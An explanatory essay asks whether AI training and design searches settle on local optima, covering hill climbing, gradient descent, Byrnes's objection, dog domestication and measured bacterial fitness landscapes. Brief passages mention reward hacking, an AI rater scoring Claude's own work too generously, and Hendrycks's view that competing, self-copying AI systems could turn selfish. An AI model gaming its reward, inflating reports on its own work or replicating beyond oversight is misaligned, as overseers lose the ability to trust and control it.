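# Do search and selection methods in AI design settle on local rather than global optima?

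## What a local optimum is, and four ways a search can end

In optimisation, a local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one may exist further away. A global optimum is the best solution there is. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because engineers write few of the rules that a modern AI system follows. Most of the rules come from a search, a process that engineers set up to propose candidates, score them and keep or move towards the better ones. Many searches improve a candidate one step at a time, and such a search can stop at a local optimum. Some people infer that AI systems are themselves local optima, meaning that they work and no small change improves them, but they are worse than a design the search could not reach. Whether this inference holds may vary with the kind of search, and it depends heavily on what "local" means and why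 the search stopped.

### Training as a search

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values of those weights. A training program starts with random weights, feeds the model a batch of examples, and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch. This method is called gradient descent. The gradient is the list of the error's slopes, one for each weight.

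The loss measures error, so lower is better. For a language model, the examples are texts, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the average over texts of −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎). The sum adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

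Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system acts, and a scoring rule returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The reward might be points in a game or a mark from a program that checks answers in mathematics. Loss and reward are both objectives, numbers that a search is meant to lower or raise. Lowering a loss is the same as raising its negative, so a valley in the loss is a peak in its negative.

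Several parts of a training run are random, including the starting weights and the order of the data. A random number generator makes these choices, and a single number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. Two runs with different seeds are independent attempts at the same training recipe.

### A row of eleven positions

A toy case is enough to define the main terms. Eleven positions stand in a row, each with a score, and higher is better.

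| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The search space X is the set of all candidates, here {0, 1, …, 10}. The objective f: X → ℝ gives each candidate a number; for example, f(2) = 5. The move set, or neighbourhood, N(x) contains the candidates one step from x, so N(x) = {x − 1, x + 1}, except that 0 and 10 have only one neighbour each. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) defines a landscape as the search space, objective and neighbourhood together.

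At each step, the search moves to the best neighbouring position if it is better than the current one, and otherwise stops. In notation, xₜ₊₁ is the y in N(xₜ) with the highest f(y), provided that f(y) > f(xₜ). *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) describes this procedure under its usual name, hill climbing.

Where the search ends depends on where it starts, which is a simple case of path dependence. A search that starts at position 4, which scores 2, moves to its better neighbour, position 3, and then to position 2, where it stops with a score of 5. A search that starts at position 5 moves through 6 and 7 to position 8, where it stops with a score of 9. All starts from 0 to 4 end on the peak of 5, and all starts from 5 to 10 end on the peak of 9.

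Position 2 is a local optimum, a candidate p such that f(p) ≥ f(x) for every x in N(p). Position 8 is the global optimum, a candidate g such that f(g) ≥ f(x) for every x in X. It is also a local optimum, because its neighbours are all in X. The basin of a peak p is the set of starting positions from which the search ends at p, B(p) = {x in X : the search from x ends at p}. The lower peak has a basin of five positions and the higher peak a basin of six.

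Restarting the search from random points and keeping the best result is a low-compute remedy for a bad start. Three random starts all miss the higher peak with probability (5/11)³, about 9%, and six all miss it less than 1% of the time. Restarting works less well when the best basin is smaller. If that basin covers a share s of the space, k random starts all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. For a basin that covers one part in a million, a 95% chance of landing in it takes about three million starts.

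A plateau is a set P of candidates, connected by single moves, on which the score is constant, so f(x) = f(y) for all x and y in P. Suppose position 5 scored 3, the same as position 6. A search that began at position 5 and accepted only strict improvements would stop at once, and position 5 would count as a local optimum by the definition above. A search that also accepted equal scores would move to position 6 and climb from there to the peak of 9. *NILS* (2012), a study of search on such landscapes, calls a point like position 6 a portal, a place on the plateau with a better neighbour.

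The other kind, a saddle point, needs more than one dimension. It is like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. The gradient at s is zero, and for small steps ε there are directions d and e with f(s + εd) > f(s) > f(s + εe). The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* lists both saddle points and local minima as reasons for a gradient to vanish, so a zero gradient alone does not prove that a search has reached a local optimum. Saddle points matter a good deal in networks with many weights.

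### "Local" depends on the moves

If the search can also jump five places left or right, it can go from position 2 to position 7, which scores 6, and then step to the peak of 9 at position 8. Position 2 is no longer a local optimum, although no score has changed. All eleven starts now end at position 8.

*A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2003) builds a family of methods on the fact that a local optimum for one set of moves need not be one for another, while a global optimum is a local optimum for every set. Terry Jones had summarised the general point in 1995 as "one operator, one landscape", where an operator is a type of move. The tutorial's practical example is clustering, which means sorting data points into groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. The standard method, k-means, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each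 centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. On large problems with many groups, it sometimes settled on results with a relative error above 100%. Hansen and Mladenović added a move that takes a centre to a data point elsewhere, and the results improved very substantially.

A search that allows wider moves has more candidates to score at each step. For a string of 50 zeros and ones, a search that flips one digit at a time has 50 neighbours to score at each step, out of about 10¹⁵ possible strings. If the search could move from any string to any other, every local optimum would be global, but a single step would require scoring every string. Practical searches fall between these extremes.

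The claim that a system is a local optimum is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which moves it refers to. Even if no small change to a network's weights would improve it, an engineer might still improve it by adding a layer, which gradient descent cannot do.

### Four endings

People often say a search "converged to a local optimum" when they have only seen its score stop rising. They may be describing any of at least four situations. The search may have stopped early, become stuck well below the best solution, found one of many nearly equal solutions, or maximized the wrong objective. Each calls for a different response, so we need to know what observations would tell them apart.

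A search that starts at position 5 with a budget of two steps ends at position 7 with a score of 6. Position 7 is not a local optimum, because the neighboring position 8 scores higher, but it still scores higher than the lower peak. The final score alone therefore can't show whether a search stopped early or got stuck at a local optimum. The direct test is to let the search continue and see whether the score rises.

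For neural networks, another sign is the size of the gradient, which should shrink towards zero as the weights approach a local optimum. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tracked it through several training runs, using very large batches to reduce noise. The gradient shrank in a small image-recognition task and in the language model BERT, at least with the optimisers that worked well. It hardly shrank in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, while training was still making progress, and it grew in a larger image task, ImageNet. Those last two runs were not approaching a point where the gradient is zero. These models are small by current standards, but they show that training can be useful without reaching a local optimum.

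The opposite mistake is to assume that a search has stopped moving because its loss curve is flat. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked the weights and presented evidence that they can still travel a long way through flat regions after the loss appears to have converged. If such a region contains a portal to a better one, the score may start to rise again later. Letting the search continue is therefore a good way to test whether it is stuck when the score rises. The test is weaker when the score stays flat, because nobody can say in general how long to wait.

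To show that a search is really trapped, we need evidence that none of the available moves improves the candidate and that something much better exists. A restart or a new kind of move that reaches a far higher score is evidence of the second. The clustering example had both. Restarts that all end with similar scores don't settle whether something much better exists. Hansen and Mladenović warn that the global optimum can be far better than the average local optimum, and even than the best of many. If a thousand broad peaks score about 5 and a single narrow one scores 9, ten restarts will very likely all end near 5, and the search will appear to have succeeded.

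That caveat matters for the third ending, where separate runs reach different solutions of about the same quality and nothing much better exists. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel give the examples of different machine learning architectures, or different combinations of training settings, that can perform equally well. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the weights, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds of the same size. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, the two in which the loss had suddenly spiked during training.

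The models with those similar scores still differed in their answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This difference may shrink somewhat in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds give to the next token, and found that larger models become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do.

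Similar scores from runs with many different seeds rule out a landscape where a lucky starting point makes the difference between a good result and a bad one. They are consistent with both the third ending and the landscape with a thousand mediocre peaks. Telling these two apart requires a comparison from outside the runs, either with a different method that does much better or with a known limit. For example, a classifier that already labels every training example correctly cannot improve its training accuracy, whichever of many solutions it has found.

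In the fourth ending, the search works but the objective is wrong. Suppose the scores in the row are test marks, and the designers want a skill that peaks at position 2. A poor search that stops on the lower peak gives them what they want. With restarts or longer jumps, the search moves to position 8, which has the highest mark but less of the skill. Designers can detect this with a second measure that the search did not optimise, which stalls or falls while the objective keeps improving. Machine learning is inherently open to this problem. The textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* notes that practitioners care about performance on a test set, which training can improve only indirectly, by optimising some other quantity. In a familiar mild case, a network's loss keeps falling on its training data while the network gets worse on new data. In reinforcement learning, researchers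 call the more striking cases reward hacking.

### Three searches, one inside another

Developing an AI system involves at least three nested searches. The innermost is gradient descent's search over weights during a training run. The next is over designs and training recipes, including the architecture, the data mixture, and the learning rate (the size of gradient descent's steps). The outermost is over research directions, where people decide what kinds of design are worth trying.

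All three appear in the work of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who studied a warm-up phase in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before training on ordinary text. Within each run, gradient descent lowers the loss from a random start. Across runs, the researchers compared five warm-up tasks, four data mixtures and four model sizes, and judged the results by ten benchmarks. The bracket task raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of mixture and size. With one of the mixtures, it made no difference at the largest of the three sizes in that comparison and lowered the score by half a point at the middle one. The same change of recipe can therefore help from one position and do nothing, or harm, from another, as a step to the left does in the row of eleven.

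Their finding is also relevant to the outermost search. Earlier researchers had attributed the warm-up's benefit to grammar, and some had designed new tasks accordingly. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent support for that explanation and recommend that future tasks target retrieving information from far back in a text. Researchers make this kind of change on evidence and judgement, without a formula to score it.

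The outer searches are slower and work with far fewer candidates, because scoring one recipe takes at least one complete run of the search inside it. In this case a standard run used 21 billion tokens, and the team could repeat only two of its set-ups with three seeds. The scores are also noisy. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each set-up for models of 154 million weights, and for some set-ups the warm-up helped in one run and hurt in another by chance alone. Anyone who judges a recipe by one such run may therefore keep the worse of two recipes.

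When a search ends well at one level, we learn little about the next level. Van der Wal and colleagues used the same family of architectures and the same collection of text in all fifty of their runs. The close scores are evidence about the search over weights, but they don't show whether another design would have beaten all fifty.

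## The argument that AI systems are found by search, not written to a specification

The inference from "a search produced this system" to "this system is a local optimum" has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Search produces most of what a capable AI system does, and people write down only a small part of it.
2. These searches improve a candidate by small steps.
3. Searches that move by small steps settle on local optima.
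4. AI systems therefore have contingent and suboptimal features.

A feature is contingent if it could easily have come out differently, for instance with another random seed, and suboptimal if a better alternative exists. A system can have contingent features without being worse as a result. The language models that van der Wal and colleagues trained from different seeds scored about the same, yet they disagreed on many individual questions. Premise 3 supports "suboptimal" only if we read "local optimum" in a stronger sense, where the search ends well below the best solution.

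The conclusion also applies only where premise 1 holds. If engineers worked out part of a system by reasoning, facts about small-step searches don't apply to that part. Whether premises 2 and 3 hold depends on the kind of search. Premise 1 is a claim about how AI is built, which people have made for nearly as long as computers have existed.

### From Turing's child machine to "AI is found"

Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that programmers should write something simple, like the mind of a child, and then educate it, instead of trying to write an adult mind. He expected that finding a good child machine would take several attempts, and he compared the process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would go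 faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Turing's version of premise 1 therefore already included a reason to think the search would not be blind.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines the argument that, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, engineers might do the same by running an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. The paper points out a selection effect that weakens this argument. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. Evolution on Earth is a single successful run, so it shows that such a search can succeed but not how many attempts it takes.

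In 2019 Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, and that general methods using more computation had then outperformed those programs. He named two such methods, search and learning. By "search" he mostly meant looking ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, but learning by gradient descent is also a search in the broad sense used here.

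Jeff Clune went further the same year in *AI-GAs*, short for AI-generating algorithms. He described most researchers as trying to discover the components of intelligence one at a time, which they would later have to fit together. He proposed that algorithms should search for the architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. If that programme succeeded, premise 1 would hold for nearly the whole system.

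More recent writers treat premise 1 as a plain description of current practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". Elmore's *AI is found, not designed* contains all three premises. It describes training as a search through all possible settings of a network, most of which would not work at all. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, regards gradient descent and natural selection as basically the same process, a local search that climbs by small improvements. She says engineers are finished when every direction they could move would make the model worse.

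Elmore is right about where the weights come from. Her claim about stopping is too strong, since the gradient in the GPT-2 run that Tran and colleagues tracked hardly shrank while the model was still improving. She also writes that engineers do not program AI at all, which leaves out much of what they do.

### What people still specify

Gradient descent sets a language model's weights. People choose most of the rest, including the architecture, the training text, the objective, and the tests used to judge whether the result is good enough. They often use trial runs to make these choices.

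How much of such a system comes from search depends on what we count. By storage size, almost all of it does. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while the code that defines and trains it is many thousands of times smaller.

The specified part of a system has much more influence than the part found by search. A single line of code that changes the learning rate affects every weight. The similar scores across seeds also suggest that, at least in small models, capability depends more on the training recipe than on the luck of the search. Premise 1 therefore looks much safer as a claim about what a model has learned than about its design.

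Researchers also search the space of designs far less thoroughly than gradient descent searches the space of weights. Pope explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this is because the best known way to turn a fixed amount of computing power into capability is to train one big model. Splitting it across millions of tiny models, each with a slightly different architecture or training process, gives worse results. Developers can use small models to tune the design first, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but they do the large run only once. Evolution, by contrast, tries a slightly different genome with nearly every birth.

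### How much of the choosing has passed to models

People now delegate some of this design work to the models. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

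Claude was at the "leads" level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the measured areas had reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk. A rater that scores Claude too generously would inflate the 26%, and outsiders have no way to check for this.

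The figure also doesn't measure what premise 1 claims. When Claude writes a data-cleaning program from a researcher's prompt, the result is ordinary code that specifies what the computer should do, just as human-written code does. Delegating work to a model increases the share of a system that comes from search only when the model proposes changes, scores them and keeps the better ones, as in the set-ups known as autoresearch. Anthropic's index does not separate this kind of work from ordinary coding.

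People still made many of the decisions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports further figures from Anthropic, which show that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) first worked more hours than humans in March 2026. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint inside the company.

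An outside assessment followed in November 2026, for which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

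Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence for such a figure. Even if staff did produce 12 times as much on individual tasks, the pace of model improvement only about doubled.

Few people can check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also read METR as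 concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, people still largely made the choices with the most influence on a model in October 2026, although with a great deal of machine help.

### Byrnes's objection: who does the design work?

The best-developed objection to premise 1 predates these figures by years. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm from an inner one. When programmers train a system to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm plays the game, and the outer algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one until it plays well. Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, to arrive the way evolution produced the brain.

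Byrnes takes this analogy to require all three of the following conditions. An outer algorithm must search for an inner one. The outer algorithm must be the "lead designer", so that people who look at the result have no idea how it works. And the inner algorithm must be intelligent without the outer one continuing to edit it. He expects AGI to satisfy at most two of these conditions.

He prefers instead to compare the human genome to the programmers' code, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model. Engineers then take the role that evolution played. He gives several reasons to expect this division of labour to last.

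The historical reason is that people invented and understood every well-known learning algorithm. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, used a complicated mixture of learning methods, and humans wrote all of them except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings.

Byrnes also thinks that automated search works well for algorithms that are extremely complicated but need little compute to run, and much less well for learning algorithms. A program that recognises trucks must capture the shapes and colours of trucks, which nobody could write down, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, and one trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

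An outer search over learning algorithms gets very little information. If each trial takes months, the search may collect only dozens of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. AlphaStar's training, by comparison, used many gigabytes of game experience. Dozens of bits are enough to tune a few settings in a human design, but not to invent a kind of algorithm that its programmers would never have thought of.

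His last reason concerns speed. A search over the weights of a fixed network can only use the operations the network provides, mostly matrix multiplication. If the task calls for a large memory or a sorted list, training may produce a clumsy imitation that runs many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. Even the best possible weights would be slow in this way, because the better design lies outside the search space, so the flaw would not come from settling on a local optimum. One commenter on the post doubted that the slowdown would be so large, since engineers can pick an architecture that fits their hardware. The commenter expected an overhead well below a factor of ten for almost any useful algorithm.

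One critic accused Byrnes of ignoring Sutton, Clune and a whole literature on evolving learning algorithms. The critic's strongest example was a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method that updates a prediction of future reward by comparing it with later predictions. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied only one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information by his calculation, and that the rest of the system would take thousands of lines of human code. The researchers had also designed their search space so that it could express existing algorithms. Byrnes reads Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as advice against writing facts about the world into programs, and notes that all of its successful examples are learning algorithms that people wrote.

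His answer is convincing for the evolved formula but weaker against a reply about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, so in some sense the trained model was itself a learning algorithm, and gradient descent had found that ability without anyone writing it down. Byrnes conceded that there is such a sense and added a note to his post, but he doubted that a model could keep building new ideas on old ones without changing its weights. A commenter suggested that the model could store the new ideas in an external memory instead.

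Later models have made Byrnes's doubt harder to maintain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours, even though deployed models generally run with fixed weights. Sixteen hours is still much less than the months a person might need to master a new field, so the question remains open.

Another commenter argued that training also shapes a network's large-scale structure, for example by turning some layers into vision layers, much as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. Byrnes guessed that specifying such a layout takes hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits, and he was happy for an automated search to find some of them. By then the two sides mostly disagreed about what to call "design".

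Byrnes's objection limits premise 1 without refuting it. He accepts that automated search produces the trained model, and he does not claim that people will be able to follow the model's thinking, but he denies that search will design the learning algorithm. The argument about local optima can therefore still apply to everything a model has learned, but applying it to architectures and training methods needs separate support. That support may exist, because the ordinary engineering Byrnes describes includes plenty of trial and error, which is also a kind of search. But engineers can make much larger changes than gradient descent can, so if we count their work as search, his objection becomes a reason to doubt premise 2.

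### Domestication and large steps

In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the point about large changes while responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between militaries would subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too.

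Dog breeders decide which animals reproduce, and many have selected against aggression for generations. This selection was harsh, but it often produced meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that control over reproduction separates domestication from blind evolution, and that people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous.

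Hendrycks's side can reply that competition may force developers to release systems they would not otherwise choose. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its designers understand much less about how it works.

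Most of this dispute is about the objective of the search, and it does not affect the argument about local optima. A breeder who keeps the calmest puppy from each litter has chosen the objective, but the breed still changes in small steps and can get stuck at a local optimum. Human guidance of this kind matters for a different problem, where a search finds the best solution to the wrong objective.

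Boudry and Friederich's remarks about variation do count against premise 2. Engineers sometimes replace a design wholesale, and companies borrow ideas from competitors, so improvements spread between lineages, which is unusual among animals. Engineers can also partly predict what a change will do, as aircraft designers do using the laws of aerodynamics. In the row of eleven positions, such a change would be a jump straight from the lower peak to the higher one.

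Such leaps happen between designs, however, and within a training run gradient descent adjusts the weights by small amounts, regardless of who chose the design. The engineers' understanding also limits how good the leaps can be. Boudry and Friederich compare developers of opaque AI systems to breeders before modern genetics, who knew that traits ran in families but not why, and whose crops occasionally turned poisonous.

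Domestication may support the conclusion about contingent features. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, notes that breeders have never fully bred the wolf's traits out of the dog. Dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle still kick when distressed, after thousands of years of selection by people who would have preferred otherwise. Breeders have to work with the animal they inherit. AI developers have more freedom because, as Pope observes, they train each new model from scratch. They can discard the old weights, along with any accidents of training those weights contain. But the architecture, data and training code often carry over to the next model, along with any accidents in them.

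## Evolution in biology and in software

Most of the support for premise 3, the claim that searches by small steps settle on local optima, comes from biology. Natural selection works on variants of organisms that already exist, and every intermediate form has to survive and breed. A species can therefore keep an awkward arrangement for millions of years if no small change improves it.

The usual example of evolution settling on a local optimum is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. The nerve starts in the brain, runs down the neck past the voice box and into the chest, loops under a large artery near the heart, and runs back up to the voice box. In a giraffe, the detour adds several metres. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a short route to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel. As the descendants of early fish evolved necks and their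 hearts moved down into the chest, the vessel pulled the nerve along. Each extra millimetre of nerve did little harm, while moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a large change in how the embryo develops.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve can work with a direct route, as it does on the right side in fewer than one person in a hundred, because the artery there developed abnormally. The standard route is less wasteful than it looks, since the nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way. Biologists picked this example because it is striking, so it is evidence that evolution can trap a design, but not of how often that happens.

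### Why landscapes have many peaks

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape. Each position is a genotype, one possible version of an organism's genes, and its height is that genotype's fitness, roughly how fast organisms with it multiply. Each step is a single mutation, and the peaks are local optima.

Separate peaks arise from interactions between genes, which biologists call epistasis. Suppose a genotype has two genes, each in state 0 or 1, and that 00 has a fitness of 5, 01 and 10 each have 4, and 11 has 6. Either mutation alone lowers fitness, but both together raise it, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis. A population at 00 that changes one gene at a time cannot reach 11 without first becoming less fit. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Artem Kaznatcheev and Sofia Vazquez Alferez, 2024) cites a theorem that a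 landscape without any reciprocal sign epistasis has only one peak.

The NK model lets theorists adjust the amount of interaction. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s. A genotype s has N genes, each in state 0 or 1, and each gene's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K others. The fitness is the average contribution:

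F(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ(sᵢ and the K genes that affect gene i)

Each fᵢ is a table of random numbers with one entry for each of the 2ᴷ⁺¹ combinations of states. If K = 0, every gene has a better state regardless of the others, and the landscape has a single peak. If K = N − 1, changing any gene redraws every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness.

In that most rugged case, a genotype and its N neighbours have independent random scores, and each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest. The chance that a given genotype is a local optimum is therefore 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2ᴺ genotypes, the expected number of local optima is 2ᴺ/(N + 1), the formula that appears in *Local Optima Networks* (2014). For N = 10 this gives 1,024/11, or about 93. For N = 20 it gives about 50,000, although the share of genotypes that are optima falls from 9.1% to 4.8%.

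Most of these peaks are also poor, because a local optimum only has to beat its N neighbours rather than every other genotype. If the contributions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then for N = 1,000 a typical local optimum is only about 0.1σ above the average genotype, while the global optimum is about 1.2σ above. In this model, a search by single mutations gets stuck well below the best solution.

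When genes interact less (small K), the highest peaks of an NK landscape have many gene variants in common, a known property listed in *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007). A search that finds one good solution is therefore already near others. The ruggedness of real landscapes thus matters, but for decades nobody had measured a large one.

### A measured landscape with 514 peaks

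In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured such a landscape in living bacteria. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. With four possible letters at each position, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. The team grew the variants together in the antibiotic, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common. This gave fitness values for 99.7% of them.

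The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. The team left out the non-working variants that had no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected part of what remained, 135,178 variants. This part had 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the ordinary bacterium. Only 74 of the 514 were high peaks, where resistance to trimethoprim was at least a hundred times the ordinary level.

The researchers then simulated evolution on the measured landscape. They started a million walks from random variants. Each walk climbed by single mutations, and larger improvements were more likely to spread. Only 14% of the peaks were high, but 76.5% of the walks ended on a high one. In a more realistic simulation of large populations, where several mutants competed at once, 73.1% of 2,600 populations reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

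The high peaks were easy to reach because their basins were large. Uphill steps led to the median low peak from 28 variants and to the median high peak from 93,597. These basins overlap, unlike those in the row of eleven positions, because a population can take any improving step, not only the best one. Nearly half of all variants had uphill paths to all 74 high peaks.

The high peak a population reached therefore depended on chance. When Papkou and colleagues ran a thousand walks from each of a thousand starting variants, the walks from a single start ended on a median of 31 different high peaks. Most of the genotypes reached were good, but the differences between them can still matter later. Some mutations found on high peaks also protect bacteria against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, and another does not, so populations that did equally well against trimethoprim could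 fare differently against the modified version.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether the result holds more widely by running the same kind of simulation on DHFR and five other measured landscapes, including a yeast gene, a fluorescent protein and part of the virus that causes COVID-19. The share of walks that ended on the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. Higher peaks had larger basins in every landscape, but in some landscapes most walks still did not reach a high peak.

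Li and Zhang also disagree with Papkou and colleagues about how rugged the DHFR landscape is. Papkou and colleagues wrote that a completely random landscape would have a similar number of peaks. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among all the variants, they got an average of 5,913 peaks, more than eleven times as many as in the real landscape. When they shuffled only the working variants, the average was 1,487. By either count, the real landscape is much smoother than a random one, which helps to explain why it was so easy to climb. In their simulations of the NK model with nine sites, the share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8.

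These experiments undermine the inference that evolution will get stuck at a bad local optimum because there are many of them. They don't show that such traps are rare in biology. A stretch of nine DNA letters is a tiny part of a genome, whereas rerouting a nerve involves many genes and the whole course of an embryo's growth, and nobody has mapped a fitness landscape on that scale.

### Climbing without reaching a peak

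Premise 3 also fails if the search never reaches a peak. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh broth with a little glucose. They regularly freeze samples so that they can later grow the descendants in competition with their ancestors. After 50,000 generations in these constant conditions, fitness was still rising. The gains had shrunk, but a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off. In one population, after more than 30,000 generations, the bacteria began to feed on citrate, which had been in the broth since the first day.

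Other laboratory populations do seem to get stuck on local optima. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?*, an article on evolving microbes for practical uses, warns that constant selection tends to drive a population up the genetically closest fitness peak and can keep it there. It proposes varying the selection so that a mutation harmful under one regime can survive under another.

Lenski's populations may just need more time, but the time needed can be enormous. Kaznatcheev argued in *Genetics* in 2019 that on some landscapes evolution cannot reach even a local peak in any reasonable time. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares this to turning the mountain into a maze. The population can always move to a fitter genotype, but the path to the peak passes through so many genotypes that the population never gets there.

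The Klee–Minty cube shows that an uphill search can take extremely long even when there is only one peak. Its points are strings of n zeros and ones, and one uphill path visits every string, taking 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 50 digits, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. There is also a path of at most 50 steps, but a search that compares only neighbouring strings may not take it.

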